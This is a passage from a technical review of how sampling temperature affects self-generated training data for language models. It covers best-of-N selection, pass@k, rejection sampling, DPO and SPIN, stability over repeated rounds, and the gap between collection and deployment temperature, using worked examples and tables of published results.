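The expected best score is μ + cσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores and c grows with the number of answers. A larger pool therefore increases the benefit of a wider spread but doesn't change the loss from a lower mean.

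Touvron and colleagues measured this effect in 2023 while developing Llama 2. They drew between 1 and 100 answers per prompt at several temperatures and plotted the highest reward-model score in each pool. For the chat model already trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best temperature with 10 to 100 samples was between 1.2 and 1.3. They plotted the same curves for the model that had only had supervised fine-tuning and found that training shifts the best temperature. They advised readjusting the temperature as training goes on.

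A probable reason for the shift is that preference training sharpens the model's distribution. Suppose it sharpens every token choice as much as lowering T to 0.7 would. Sampling the trained model at T = 1.3 is then the same as sampling the original model at T = 0.7 × 1.3 = 0.91, so a collection temperature of 1.3 may be less extreme than it sounds.

### The best temperature rises with the number of samples

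When a checker marks answers right or wrong, rejection sampling has something to train on for a given problem only if at least one of the k sampled answers is correct. The chance of this is called pass@k. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how pass@k depends on temperature. They did no training, but their measurements are unusually thorough, covering four models and three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures.

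The table gives pass@k for Mistral-7B-Instruct on 359 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It leaves out problems that the model solved less than once in 1,000 attempts even at its best temperature.

| Answers per problem | T = 0.3 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6% | 16.4% | 14.3% | 7.2% |
| 16 | 38.0% | 47.5% | 46.6% | 33.1% |
| 256 | 60.8% | 81.4% | 82.1% | 67.1% |

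With one sample, 0.3 is the best temperature and 1.4 is very poor, but with 256 samples even 1.4 beats 0.3. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the best temperature was higher with 1,024 samples than with a single sample, and in the other two it was the same. The best temperature still varies considerably between models and tasks. With 16 samples, it ranged from 0.5 to 1.2 on the programming and mathematics benchmarks.

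Orly and colleagues trace the rise to the difficulty of the questions. They define a question's hardness as the number of attempts needed for a 63% chance of success:

H = −1 / ln(1 − P)

where P is the success rate of a single attempt at the question's best temperature. A question with P = 1% has a hardness of about 100. Harder questions usually had higher best temperatures. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the average for Mistral rose from 0.49 among the easier questions to 0.70 among the harder ones, leaving out questions that were best answered at a temperature near zero. There was one exception among the four models on this benchmark: for Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 1.14 to 0.99.

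The number of samples determines which questions matter. With 16 samples, the model will almost certainly solve a question that it gets right half the time, and almost certainly fail one that it gets right once in 10,000 attempts. Changing the temperature makes little difference to either. With K samples, one more attempt raises the chance of success by about

(1/H) · exp(−K/H)

which is largest when H = K. A budget of 16 samples therefore puts most of the weight on questions with a hardness between about 5 and 100, and a budget of 256 on those between about 80 and 1,600. Since the harder group tends to need a higher temperature, the best overall temperature rises too.

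This is convenient for developers, who know how many samples they can draw but often not how hard their prompts are. Orly and colleagues tested how much a mismatch in difficulty matters by randomly reweighting the questions, choosing temperatures on the reweighted set and scoring them on the original one. Even when the reweighting was severe, about 90% of the choices lost less than 10% of the pass rate.

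Mixing temperatures within one pool to cover both easy and hard questions brings little gain. With 16 samples from Mistral, the best possible mixture solved 47.5% of the programming problems, the same as T = 0.8 alone, and an even spread over the whole range solved 41.9%. Splitting a pool between two temperatures halves the samples each question gets at the temperature that suits it. In the simplest case, the split helps only if a single compromise temperature has less than half the success rate of the ideal one.

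The best temperature also depends on how many correct answers the developer keeps. If the developer keeps one per problem, pass@k is the right measure. If the developer keeps them all, the expected number per problem is k times the single-attempt success rate, so the same temperature maximizes it for every k. With 16 samples for each of 100 of these programming problems, Mistral would produce about 298 correct answers at T = 0.3, but they would cover only 38 problems. At T = 0.8, it would produce about 262 correct answers covering 47 or 48 problems. The T = 0.3 dataset is larger, but more of it is repeated solutions to easy problems.

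### What the winning answers teach

Selection favours high-scoring answers, but only from among those that the sampler produced. Ignoring ties, the best of N answers follows the distribution

π_best(y|x) = N · π_T(y|x) · F_T(r(x,y))^(N−1)

Here π_T is the policy as sampled at temperature T, r is the reward, and F_T(r) is the share of its answers that score no higher than r. The last factor is the chance that none of the other N − 1 answers scores higher. Selection therefore reweights the distribution at the collection temperature, not the model's distribution at T = 1.

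The difference matters most where the reward doesn't depend on the choice of token. In the three-token example, A has a probability of 90% at T = 1. If every token gets the same score, A appears in 83% of winners sampled at T = 1.3 and 96% of winners sampled at T = 0.7. Fine-tuning uses unscaled probabilities, so it moves the model's 90% towards the figure in the data. Rejection sampling at a high temperature therefore tends to flatten the model's distribution, while in DPO, rejected answers sampled at a high temperature tend to sharpen it.

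A filter removes rare tokens only to the extent that they ruin answers. Suppose that each C token has a 20% chance of ruining a 200-token answer, and that a perfect checker discards every ruined answer. At T = 1.3, about 35% of answers survive, so a pool of four contains at least one survivor 82% of the time. The survivors still average 4.2 C tokens each, compared with 5.2 before filtering and 2 in unfiltered answers at T = 1. Training on them makes C more likely, but it also gives the model examples of text that continues successfully after a C, which the robustness account requires.

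### What the filter misses

Many real checkers look only at the final answer, so they can accept a solution in which two errors cancel or the model guessed. Hi-ToM, the third benchmark used by Orly and colleagues, shows how a high temperature might produce correct answers by chance. It consists of multiple-choice questions, each with 15 options, about what characters believe about one another's beliefs. A random guess has a 1 in 15 chance of being right, so 16 random guesses include a correct one 67% of the time. With 16 samples, the best temperatures on this benchmark ranged from 1.2 to 3.0, well above most of those for programming, where random text almost never passes the tests.

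Guessing probably accounts for part of this gap, especially because the analysis included only questions that the models got right less than 30% of the time. Rejection sampling with such a checker would keep the lucky guesses, along with whatever reasoning came before them.

As good answers become scarcer, bad ones also make up a larger share of what an imperfect checker accepts. Suppose a checker accepts every good answer and mistakenly accepts 1% of bad ones. If half the answers are good, about 1% of the accepted answers are bad. If a higher temperature or harder problems reduce the share of good answers to 2%, about a third of the accepted answers are bad. Drawing more samples produces more accepted answers but doesn't change this proportion.

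Reward models have a related weakness, because an answer may score highest due to an error in its score. In a simple example, an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. At the lower temperature, quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5. At the higher temperature, these rise to 1.2 for quality and 1.5 for the error, because the reward model is less reliable on unusual text. Raising the temperature then increases the average score of the highest-scoring of 100 answers from 2.8 to 4.8, but lowers its average true quality from 2.2 to 1.9.

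The Llama 2 curves have this limitation because they plot the reward model's score, so some of the advantage at temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 could come from answers that the reward model overrated. Developers can check for this by having the winners at each temperature scored by people or by a second reward model trained on different data. Xiao and colleagues saw a hint of the same problem in their DPO experiments, where choosing an answer two standard deviations above the mean worked slightly better than choosing the best of 400.

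### High temperature against varied approaches

The studies described so far measured only the sampled answers, but Gurung and colleagues also measured the models trained on them. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by rejection sampling on the hard programming problems described earlier, which it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts, and kept only programs that passed the tests. Their default temperature was 0.85. They chose 1.5 as their high temperature because the number of problems solved at least once rose up to that point, levelled off, and then collapsed at T = 2.5, when the text became incoherent.

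They compared this with two ways of prompting for different approaches. In verbalized sampling, the model lists several approaches with an estimated probability for each. In their own method, Groot, the model builds a decision tree of possible approaches and picks distinct paths through it. With either method, the model then writes a full solution for each approach in a separate call, where it is told to reason as if the idea were its own. They used these prompts only to collect data and tested every model on the plain problem.

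The table gives results on hard LiveCodeBench problems, again meaning those the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. Each figure for a trained model is the average of three training runs.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 1.3% | 7.4% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.0% |
| 64 ordinary samples | 0.4% | 2.5% | 8.7% |
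| 4 samples at T = 1.5 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 10.8% |
| 64 samples at T = 1.5 | 0.4% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 samples, Groot | 1.5% | 8.0% | 19.5% |
| 4 samples, verbalized sampling | 2.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |

Training on the correct answers from four ordinary samples per problem had almost no effect, which is unsurprising because only 44 answers passed the tests. Raising the temperature helped, and the amount of data doesn't fully explain the improvement. Drawing 64 ordinary samples per problem produced 749 correct answers, but training on them worked less well than training on the correct answers from four samples per problem at T = 1.5, which covered only 60 problems.

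Training on varied approaches improved pass@64 far more than raising the temperature did, but it also lowered pass@1. Across all LiveCodeBench problems, including the easy ones, training with verbalized sampling lowered pass@1 from 34.3% to 32.8% and raised pass@64 from 50.3% to 58.5%. Training on four samples at T = 1.5 raised both slightly, to 34.7% and 52.1%.

Answer length, as well as variety, may explain the advantage of the prompted data. Models trained on it wrote much longer answers, and longer reasoning can help on hard problems whether or not the approaches vary. On problems from the training set, an 8,000-token limit cut off 33% of answers from the model trained with verbalized sampling, compared with 3% for the original model. The cut-off answers may also account for part of the drop in pass@1.

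Gurung and colleagues also tried training only on programs that failed the tests. Training on wrong answers from verbalized sampling gave a pass@64 of 20.3% on the hard problems, and training on those from Groot gave 17.1%. Both beat training on correct answers from 64 samples at T = 1.5. Wrong answers from four ordinary samples gave 7.1%, no better than the original model. A program can fail because of one bug and still use a sound algorithm, so failed attempts at new approaches may have taught the model something that more solutions of the usual kind could not. Correct answers from each prompting method still did better than wrong ones, by two to three points.

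The filter mattered even less for ordinary prompts at a high temperature. With 64 samples at T = 1.5, pass@64 was 10.7% after training on correct answers, 10.2% after training on wrong ones and 9.6% after training on both. So the filter discarding failures can't explain the benefit of the higher temperature here. This may not carry over to other kinds of data, because a capable model's failed program is usually still a coherent attempt, unlike the broken text that very high temperatures produce.

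The two methods can be combined by raising the temperature only while the model plans. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of training problems solved from 146 to 169 with Groot and from 143 to 162 with verbalized sampling. Temperatures above 1 did more harm than good when the model wrote the solution. The effect on the trained models was small and mixed. With planning at T = 1.5 and solutions at T = 1, pass@64 on the hard LiveCodeBench problems rose from 19.5% to 20.5% for Groot but fell from 23.1% to 21.5% for verbalized sampling.

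The effects of temperature and variety of approach were more clearly additive in a second task, planning about the next 200 words of a novel. Each plan was scored by the percentage by which it improved the original model's prediction of the real passage. With 16 plans for each of 6,295 training passages, raising the temperature from 0.85 to 1.5 increased the number of passages with at least one plan scoring above 5% from 1,921 to 5,326. Verbalized sampling at T = 1.5 reached almost the same number, 5,310.

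The trained models differed more. The share of test passages where at least one of 16 plans was above 10% was as follows.

| Training data | T = 0.85 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| Verbalized sampling | 13.7% | 15.1% |

The two sets of plans collected at T = 1.5 covered nearly the same number of passages at the 5% level, yet training on one of them produced a clearly better model. Counting how many prompts yield an acceptable answer is therefore not enough to choose a collection method.

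Developers often use rejection sampling to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but in experiments by Gurung and colleagues, the benefit of a higher temperature did not last through that later training. They ran the same reinforcement learning from several starting models and averaged pass@64 over the hard problems of LiveCodeBench and a second benchmark, OJBench. The score was 11.4% when training started from the original model, 10.9% from the model trained on four ordinary samples, and 10.2% from the model trained on four samples at T = 1.5. Scores were higher from the models trained on varied approaches, at 16.0% with verbalized sampling and 18.0% with Groot.

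A much stronger source of data did not make up for a lack of variety. Ordinary samples from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model brought the small model to 13.4% on the same combined measure, before any reinforcement learning and with a longer token limit. The small model's own answers from verbalized sampling brought it to 22.8%. Varied approaches also had an advantage in a second small model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, but the researchers did not repeat the temperature comparison there.

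### A temperature sweep with no selection

Some developers train on all the synthetic data they generate. *BARE* (Zhu, Asawa and colleagues, 2025) tested temperature in this setting. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 1,000 training examples for each of three tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned the same model on them without ranking or filtering them by reward. Two tasks involved answering questions from supplied documents, on general knowledge (HotpotQA) and medicine (PubMedQA), and the third involved predicting a program's output from a description of the program.

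| Collection temperature | HotpotQA | PubMedQA | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 53% | 18.6% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 75% | 22.9% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 72% | 20.6% |
| 1.0 | 49% | 72% | 20.1% |

The lowest temperature did best on two tasks and worst on the third. Most of these differences could be due to chance. HotpotQA and PubMedQA had only 100 test questions each, so their standard errors are 4 to 5 points. The third task had 442, so its standard error is about 2 points.

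Temperature had a clearer effect on the examples themselves, at least for output prediction. Raising T from 0.5 to 1.0 reduced the average similarity between examples from 0.450 to 0.365, but it also lowered their quality. To measure quality, Zhu and colleagues hid each synthetic example among three real ones and asked a strong model to pick the worst. The model failed to pick the synthetic example 53% of the time at T = 0.5 but only 33% at T = 1.0. Zhu and colleagues did not filter the examples, so they trained on the worse ones too.

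A different source of variety worked better on two of the three tasks. The base model, which has had no instruction training, wrote a first draft of each example at T = 0.7, and the instruction-tuned model corrected it. Training on these examples gave 58% on HotpotQA, 73% on PubMedQA and 28.1% on output prediction.

The sweep provides no evidence that temperatures near 1 help unfiltered data, but the unfiltered programs collected at T = 1.5 did help. The two studies tested the trained models differently. Zhu and colleagues scored one answer per question, and the higher temperature also barely changed pass@1 in the programming study. It helped mainly when the trained model had many attempts, when varied answers are most useful.

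## Self-play and repeated rounds of self-generated data

Many developers repeat the collection step, sampling each new batch of answers from the newly trained model. A temperature that suits the first round may not suit the third, because the answers then come from a different model.

Preference training tends to sharpen a model's distribution, and a sharper model gives answers that are more alike at the same temperature. Suppose each round sharpens every token choice as much as lowering the temperature by 10% would, and the developer always samples at T = 0.7. For 20-token answers with the same odds as in the three-token example, the effect is as follows.

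| Round | Equivalent temperature for the original model | Two answers identical | Setting that would restore the first round's variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 22% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 35% | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 50% | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 64% | 0.96 |

By the fourth round, a developer who draws two answers per prompt would get no usable pair from 64% of prompts, even though the sampling temperature never changed. This may be why the best temperature shifted during the training of Llama 2.

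Real models do not always lose variety this quickly. Jin and colleagues ran up to five rounds of DPO on a Mistral-7B model that they had already fine-tuned on mathematics. They drew 20 answers per problem and paired a random correct one with a random wrong one. On the MATH benchmark, their best checkpoint came after the fourth round and had a pass@100 of 68.5% at T = 0.7, compared with 67.8% before DPO. If the model had settled on one answer per problem, it would have scored far lower, because its most likely answer was right only 25% of the time. On the easier GSM8K, the best checkpoint came after the first round.

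How much the temperature matters in later rounds depends on which answers the model writes itself.

### Human answers against the model's own

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024) introduced self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which needs no judge. It starts from prompts with human-written answers. In each round, the previous round's model answers every prompt, and the human answer is always chosen over the model's. The loss has the same form as DPO's, with the previous round's model as the reference. In one example, the starting model answered a question about commuting in Southampton with percentages that it had probably made up. After one round, it described the town's transport without them.

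In this design, temperature affects only the rejected answers. The published algorithm samples from the model's unscaled distribution (T = 1). The theory shows that a model whose distribution matches the human answers is already at the minimum of the loss, so training can stop there. The proof requires the chosen and rejected answers to have the same distribution at that point, which they do only at T = 1.

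The formula of Pan and colleagues for the DPO optimum shows what would happen instead. For one-token answers and β = 1, the next policy is

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) · p_human(y) / π_T(y)

where π_T is the current policy as sampled at temperature T. At T = 1, π and π_T cancel, and the policy matches the human answers after one round. At other temperatures, the policy stops changing only when π_T equals p_human. The model's answers then look human at the collection temperature, but not at T = 1. If human writers choose A, B and C 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, repeated rounds lead to these unscaled probabilities:

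| Collection temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 80.5% | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.3 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Sampling the rejected answers at a high temperature therefore sharpens the model, as the avoidance account predicts, and sampling them at a low temperature flattens it. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and longer answers complicate the calculation. But nothing counteracts the bias, because the label depends only on whether a person or the model wrote the answer. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticize SPIN for a related reason, which is that it assumes the model's answers are always worse than the human ones.

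### Both answers from the model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model supplies both the answers and the labels. It writes a new prompt modelled on examples from a starting dataset, samples several answers, scores each from 0 to 5, and pairs the best with the worst. Both answers come from the same temperature, so its sharpening and flattening effects largely cancel unless the model, acting as judge, consistently prefers answers with fewer rare tokens. According to *Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* (2024), the developers kept the temperature fixed at 0.6 or 0.7, and developers have traditionally set it by hand in repeated DPO.

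The bigger risk is that the pairs stop being informative. Xu and colleagues applied the self-rewarding method to Mistral-7B, whereas the original work used a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The model gave about 80% of its own answers a score of 4 out of 5. If the scores were independent, all four answers in a pool of four would get a 4 about 41% of the time, leaving no basis for choosing between them. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.9% after the first round, 20.8% after the second and 19.7% after the third. A higher temperature might have spread the scores, but a judge this weak could easily have missed the differences between answers.

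Their own method varies the quality of the answers through the prompt and needs no judge. It asks the model for a chosen answer that deserves 10 out of 10 and a rejected answer that deserves a lower score. The lower score rises from 3 in the first round to 5 in the second and 7 in the third (one passage of the paper gives 9), so the two answers get closer in quality. With this schedule, Mistral-7B's win rate rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. With the lower score fixed at 3, it ended at 23.7%.

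The 2.2-point gap is not much larger than the standard error of about 1.5 points for a single result on 805 questions, though it fits Jin and colleagues' finding that hard negatives make better training data. Sampling at a lower temperature can also produce closer pairs, but Xu and colleagues did not test this and report no sampling temperature.

### When the model also writes the tasks

In Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Language Self-Play, three systems from 2025, a model also invents the tasks it learns from. Such a system has two collection temperatures, one for writing tasks and one for answering them. *Montessori-Instruct* (2024), a method for generating training data suited to a particular student model, samples answers at T = 0.6 to keep them dependable. It uses a higher temperature for instructions, to get a varied set from which it can pick the most informative. It also applies two penalties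 against repetition, which suggests that temperature alone did not prevent duplicates.

The answering temperature can also change which tasks look useful. A common approach is to reward the task writer for problems that the model solves only some of the time. Suppose two problems have one-token answers, each with a single wrong alternative, and the model gets one right 80% of the time at T = 1 and the other 20%. At T = 0.5, the success rates become 94% and 6%. One problem now looks too easy and the other too hard, although the model has not changed. The same thing would happen at a fixed temperature if the model sharpened over several rounds.

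### How repeated rounds can collapse or oscillate

Chen and colleagues, whose one-round results explain when sampling affects the optimum, also analysed what happens when each policy helps to produce the next. They again use IPO, and add two settings that range from 0 to 1:

- α controls how closely the reference model follows the policy. At 0, the developer keeps the original reference model throughout. At 1, the latest policy becomes the reference in every round.
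- λ is the share of answers that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source π_0, such as an older model.

In round t, the reference model, the sampler and the resulting policy are

π_ref,t ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α)

μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0

π_(t+1) ∝ π_ref,t · exp(βPμ_t)

As before, their β is the inverse of the usual one, and Pμ_t lists each answer's average win rate against the sampler.

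The first case is preferences that follow a consistent ranking, as in their one-round theorem. If the policy settles, the formulas imply that the log-odds of A over B equal their value in the original reference model plus β/(1 − α) times the difference in win rates. Raising α from 0 to 0.9 therefore has the same eventual effect as multiplying β by ten. At α = 1, each round adds to the log-odds again, so the policy never settles short of collapse. Chen and colleagues prove that its entropy falls towards zero and the probability of the best answer approaches one.

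This can happen quickly in the earlier example, where A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 90% and A beats C 95%. The table gives A's probability when β is 4, all sampling is on-policy, and the policy and reference start uniform.

| After round | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| 2 | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| 3 | 62% | 77% | 89% |
| 5 | 62% | 80% | 98% |

Like SPIN, the methods of Xu and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues use the latest model as the reference (α = 1). SPIN's human answers give the policy a fixed target, which prevents this kind of collapse. The other two methods have no such target, but each ran for only three rounds in its main experiments.

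If preferences form a cycle, the policy may never settle. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. When A becomes common, C gains because it beats A, and then B gains because it beats C. With a uniform reference and a uniform fixed source, Chen and colleagues show that the policy keeps oscillating around an even split if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1

If each answer wins 70% of the time, a is 0.2. With fully on-policy sampling, the policy starts to oscillate when β exceeds about 7.5 at α = 0.5 and about 3.8 at α = 0.9. Drawing half the answers from the fixed source doubles both limits. At α = 1, the policy oscillates at any β as long as some sampling is on-policy.

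They also give a condition that guarantees convergence for any preferences:

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − ½‖ < 1

The last factor is the matrix's spectral norm, which measures how far the preferences are from 50–50. The condition is conservative. For the same 70% cycle at α = 0.5, it guarantees convergence only for β below about 2.9, although oscillation around an even split does not begin until β reaches 7.5.

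To test the theory, the researchers built preference matrices from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset of 35,331 answers that people scored on several qualities. Each matrix covered four answers to one prompt. For every pair of answers, they picked one quality at random and turned the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 consistent ones, and they ran the formulas for 3,000 rounds on each. Raising α or βλ made the policy swing more widely, on average, on the cyclic matrices and drove entropy close to zero on the consistent ones.

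The simulation shows that the two effects can occur without hand-picked matrices, but it didn't use a language model. The cycles also come partly from the method, because it might compare A with B on correctness and B with C on verbosity. The counts are therefore poor evidence of how often human preferences are cyclic.

### What the theory implies for temperature

The model of Chen and colleagues has no sampling temperature. It flattens the sampling distribution by mixing in a fixed distribution, whereas temperature rescales the policy's own distribution. For one-token answers near an even split, sampling at temperature T has the same effect on stability as setting λ to 1/T with a uniform fixed distribution. Sampling at T = 2 would stabilize a cyclic policy as much as drawing half the answers from the uniform distribution. Sampling at T = 0.7 would make oscillation more likely than ordinary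 on-policy sampling at T = 1.

The equivalence no longer holds once the policy has become concentrated. After five rounds at α = 1 in the table above, C's probability is about 0.007%. Sampling at T = 1.3 raises C's share of the data to only 0.06%, while taking 10% of the data from a uniform source raises it to 3.3%. A fixed source keeps supplying answers that the policy now rarely produces, while sampling at a raised temperature supplies fewer of them as the policy sharpens.

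Flatter sampling also does little to stop the collapse. Drawing A, B and C equally often in every round, the limit of a very high temperature, still takes A to 95% after five rounds at α = 1, compared with 98% for on-policy sampling, because the preferences favour A whichever answers the developer compares. Keeping the original reference model limits A to about 60% with either sampler. Chen and colleagues' claim that even a more diverse reference model cannot prevent concentration in the long run is true at α = 1. At lower values, the settled policy retains the original reference model's log-odds in full, so a more diverse reference still helps.

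These calculations assume unlimited comparisons and a policy that reaches its optimum in every round. They leave out a practical effect of temperature, which also determines whether a small pool contains two different answers.

### Raising or lowering the temperature between rounds

Most of these projects keep one temperature throughout. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) trains a model to add geometric constraints to engineering sketches. It uses T = 1.0 in both rounds of DPO and both rounds of expert iteration, a repeated form of rejection sampling. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues has a separate temperature setting for each round, but they report only one value per model for their main results.

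*Can Large Language Models Invent Algorithms to Improve Themselves?* does compare schedules. It uses repeated DPO to train a model that writes Python functions for merging several language models into one. The schedule lowers the temperature each round:

T_t = T_1 / (1 + 0.2(t − 1))

A starting temperature of 1.2 therefore falls to 1.0 in the second round and 0.86 in the third. The experiment compared this schedule with a fixed temperature, for starting values of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.2. The output of each round was sorted into duplicates, functions that ran and various kinds of failure.

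The model produced more duplicates at a fixed T = 0.2 than at the higher temperatures. T = 0.7 gave the most working functions in the first round, but the number then fell sharply. T = 1.2 gave fewer at first, but the number fell less in later rounds, as would be expected if the model sharpens during training. Lowering the temperature each round increased duplicates in later rounds but reduced broken code, for a small net gain in working functions.

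That is weak evidence for lowering the temperature in general. The comparison lasted three rounds and measured how many functions ran, not how well the merged models performed. A function can run and still be useless, and a program that repeats safe code will make few errors. Code also has stricter requirements than chat, where a rare token seldom makes a whole answer unusable.

*Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) describes LLOME, a system that raises the sampling temperature when outputs become too similar. LLOME trains the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to improve sequences of symbols in puzzles that imitate protein design. It normally samples at six temperatures from 0.6 to 1.6. After each round, it measures the average share of positions at which the generated sequences differ. If the share is below 7.5%, it adds 0.6 to every temperature, so the highest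 becomes 2.2. If the share is between 7.5% and 10%, it adds 0.4. A third band adds 0.2, but the paper prints the same number for its lower and upper limits.

The rule is based on measured variety, which is more sensible than assuming that every model sharpens at the same rate. Even with the rule, some DPO runs ended early because the model no longer produced enough unique sequences to start the next round. Supervised fine-tuning and the researchers' own loss, MargE, produced far more unique sequences in the same system. MargE rewards larger improvements more and includes a term that preserves the reference model's range of outputs. The experiments compare losses, so they don't measure how much worse DPO would have done without the rule.

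LLOME may also undo part of the effect of raising the temperature. From each batch of ten samples, it selects the one to which the model assigns the highest probability for further editing, and it later removes sequences whose probability is below a threshold. Both steps favour the kind of output the model would have produced at a lower temperature.

### Keeping earlier answers and adding outside data

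Reusing answers from earlier rounds can restore variety without changing the temperature, because the model was less sharpened when it wrote them. Jin and colleagues tested this with three rounds of DPO on Gemma-2-2B-it, drawing two new answers per prompt in each round. They ranked the new answers either alone or together with those from earlier rounds, and paired the best with the worst. Llama-3-70B judged the results on AlpacaEval 2.

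| Answers in the pool | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 47.0% | 48.4% |
| Current round only | 55.1% | 66.6% |
| Current and previous round | 55.6% | 70.9% |
| Current and all previous rounds | 56.0% | 72.5% |

Keeping every earlier answer raised the raw win rate by almost 6 points but only 1 point after correcting for length, so most of the gain probably came from longer answers. The corrected gain is also smaller than the standard error of a single result, which is about 1.7 points.

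The larger pool also complicates the comparison. By the third round, it held six answers per prompt instead of two, which raises the expected margin from 1.13σ to 2.53σ if scores are normally distributed with the same spread. Drawing six new answers would have had a similar effect but would have taken more compute. Since the earlier models were weaker, their answers were probably rejected more often than chosen. Part of the training may then have taught the model to avoid mistakes it no longer made.

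Answers from other models can add approaches that no earlier version of the model would have tried. Sun and colleagues found in experiments that whether these answers work better than the model's own depends on the model and its stage of training. Mixing the two may also help, since Pan and colleagues improved off-policy data by adding a small share of the model's own answers.

### Whether a higher temperature restores lost variety

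If training has only sharpened the distribution, raising the temperature reverses the change exactly, as in the first table of this section. But if it has also changed the relative probabilities of the less likely answers, no temperature can restore the old distribution.

Suppose A and B are good openings, C is a mistake, and their original probabilities were 90%, 9% and 1%. After several rounds of training, the probabilities are 99%, 0.5% and 0.5%. B and C are now equally likely at every temperature. Returning B to 9% requires a temperature of about 2.4, which also raises C to 9%, nine times its original share.

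The experiments show signs of both outcomes. At T = 1.2, the model that wrote merging functions still produced relatively many that worked after its output at 0.7 had deteriorated, so a higher temperature could still recover some of the variety it had lost at the lower one. In LLOME, models trained with supervised fine-tuning or MargE produced valid sequences less than 20% of the time when they changed more than 30% of the positions in the input. The training pairs never differed by more than 25%, so these models had no examples of such large changes to learn from. With DPO, the share of invalid sequences increased over the rounds, and Chen, Stanton and colleagues suspect that training had moved probability onto them. Raising the temperature of such a model would produce more unique sequences, but many would be useless.

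Counting unique answers cannot show whether a higher temperature has restored variety or only added noise. A better test would sample the original model at the first round's temperature and the current model at a higher one, chosen so that both models give the same share of acceptable answers. If the current model's acceptable answers contain fewer distinct approaches, the developer needs another source of variety, such as answers from earlier rounds, other models, or prompts that ask for a different approach.

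## Collecting at one temperature and deploying at another

A high temperature may restore variety during training, but a developer might collect answers at T = 1.2 and then serve the trained model at 0.6. The mismatch account predicts that this gap lowers quality. Testing the prediction involves three temperatures: the collection temperature, T_c; the deployment temperature, T_d; and the scoring temperature, T_s, at which the training software computes the probabilities that enter the loss. DPO normally uses T_s = 1, regardless of T_c and T_d.

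### The size of the gap

At one position in an answer, the gap between sampling and scoring is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities:

D = Σ_i π_Tc(i) · log( π_Tc(i) / π(i) )

where π_Tc is the policy as sampled at T_c and π is the unscaled policy. In the three-token example, where A has a probability of 90%, B 9% and C 1%, D is 0.029 at T_c = 0.7 and 0.024 at T_c = 1.3. These are small numbers, but they add up. Over 200 tokens they come to 5.8 and 4.8, so a typical answer sampled at 0.7 is about 320 times as probable under the sampler as under the policy that DPO scores. At 1.3 the factor is about 125. Data from any temperature other than 1 are therefore off-policy to a degree, even if the model wrote every word. (The consistency weight that Wang and colleagues used is another measure of this kind.)

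For DPO, the gap is not an error in the loss, which can compare any two answers.

Deployment then rescales the result. If training adds Δ to the log-odds of token A over token B, the deployed model's log-odds are

(1/T_d) · ( log[ π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) ] + Δ )

Suppose training doubles the odds of A over B at T = 1. At a deployment temperature of 0.7, the odds are then 2.7 times those of the original model at the same temperature, and at 1.3 they are 1.7 times as high. Deploying at a lower temperature therefore amplifies whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes.

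A developer who knows the deployment temperature T_d could compute the log-probabilities of both the policy and the reference model at T_d during DPO. For one-token answers, this is the same as replacing β with β/T_d. For longer answers the two changes differ, because the model predicts the later tokens of the chosen and rejected answers from different contexts.

### Scoring errors in online reinforcement learning

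Online reinforcement learning is more sensitive to the temperature gap, because its update rule is derived for answers sampled from the same distribution used to compute their probabilities. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

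Consider one position in the text. Let q_i be the probability with which the sampler drew token i, and p_i its unscaled probability. Let A_i be the average advantage of answers that continue with token i, and Ā the average over all sampled continuations. If the software samples at T but scores as if T were 1, the logit of token i changes on average in proportion to

q_i A_i − p_i Ā = q_i (A_i − Ā) + Ā (q_i − p_i)

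The intended term, q_i(A_i − Ā), raises tokens that lead to better answers than average. The other term, Ā(q_i − p_i), depends only on how well answers with this opening tend to do. Suppose that all three tokens are equally good, that the answers were sampled at T = 1.3, and that Ā is 1. The logits should stay the same, but A's falls while B's and C's rise. If Ā is −1, the changes reverse. Training therefore flattens the distribution after promising openings and sharpens it after poor ones, even when the tokens are equally good. Advantages average to zero over the whole group, but not after each opening, so these errors need not cancel.

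Scoring at the sampling temperature replaces p_i with q_i and leaves

(1/T) · q_i (A_i − Ā)

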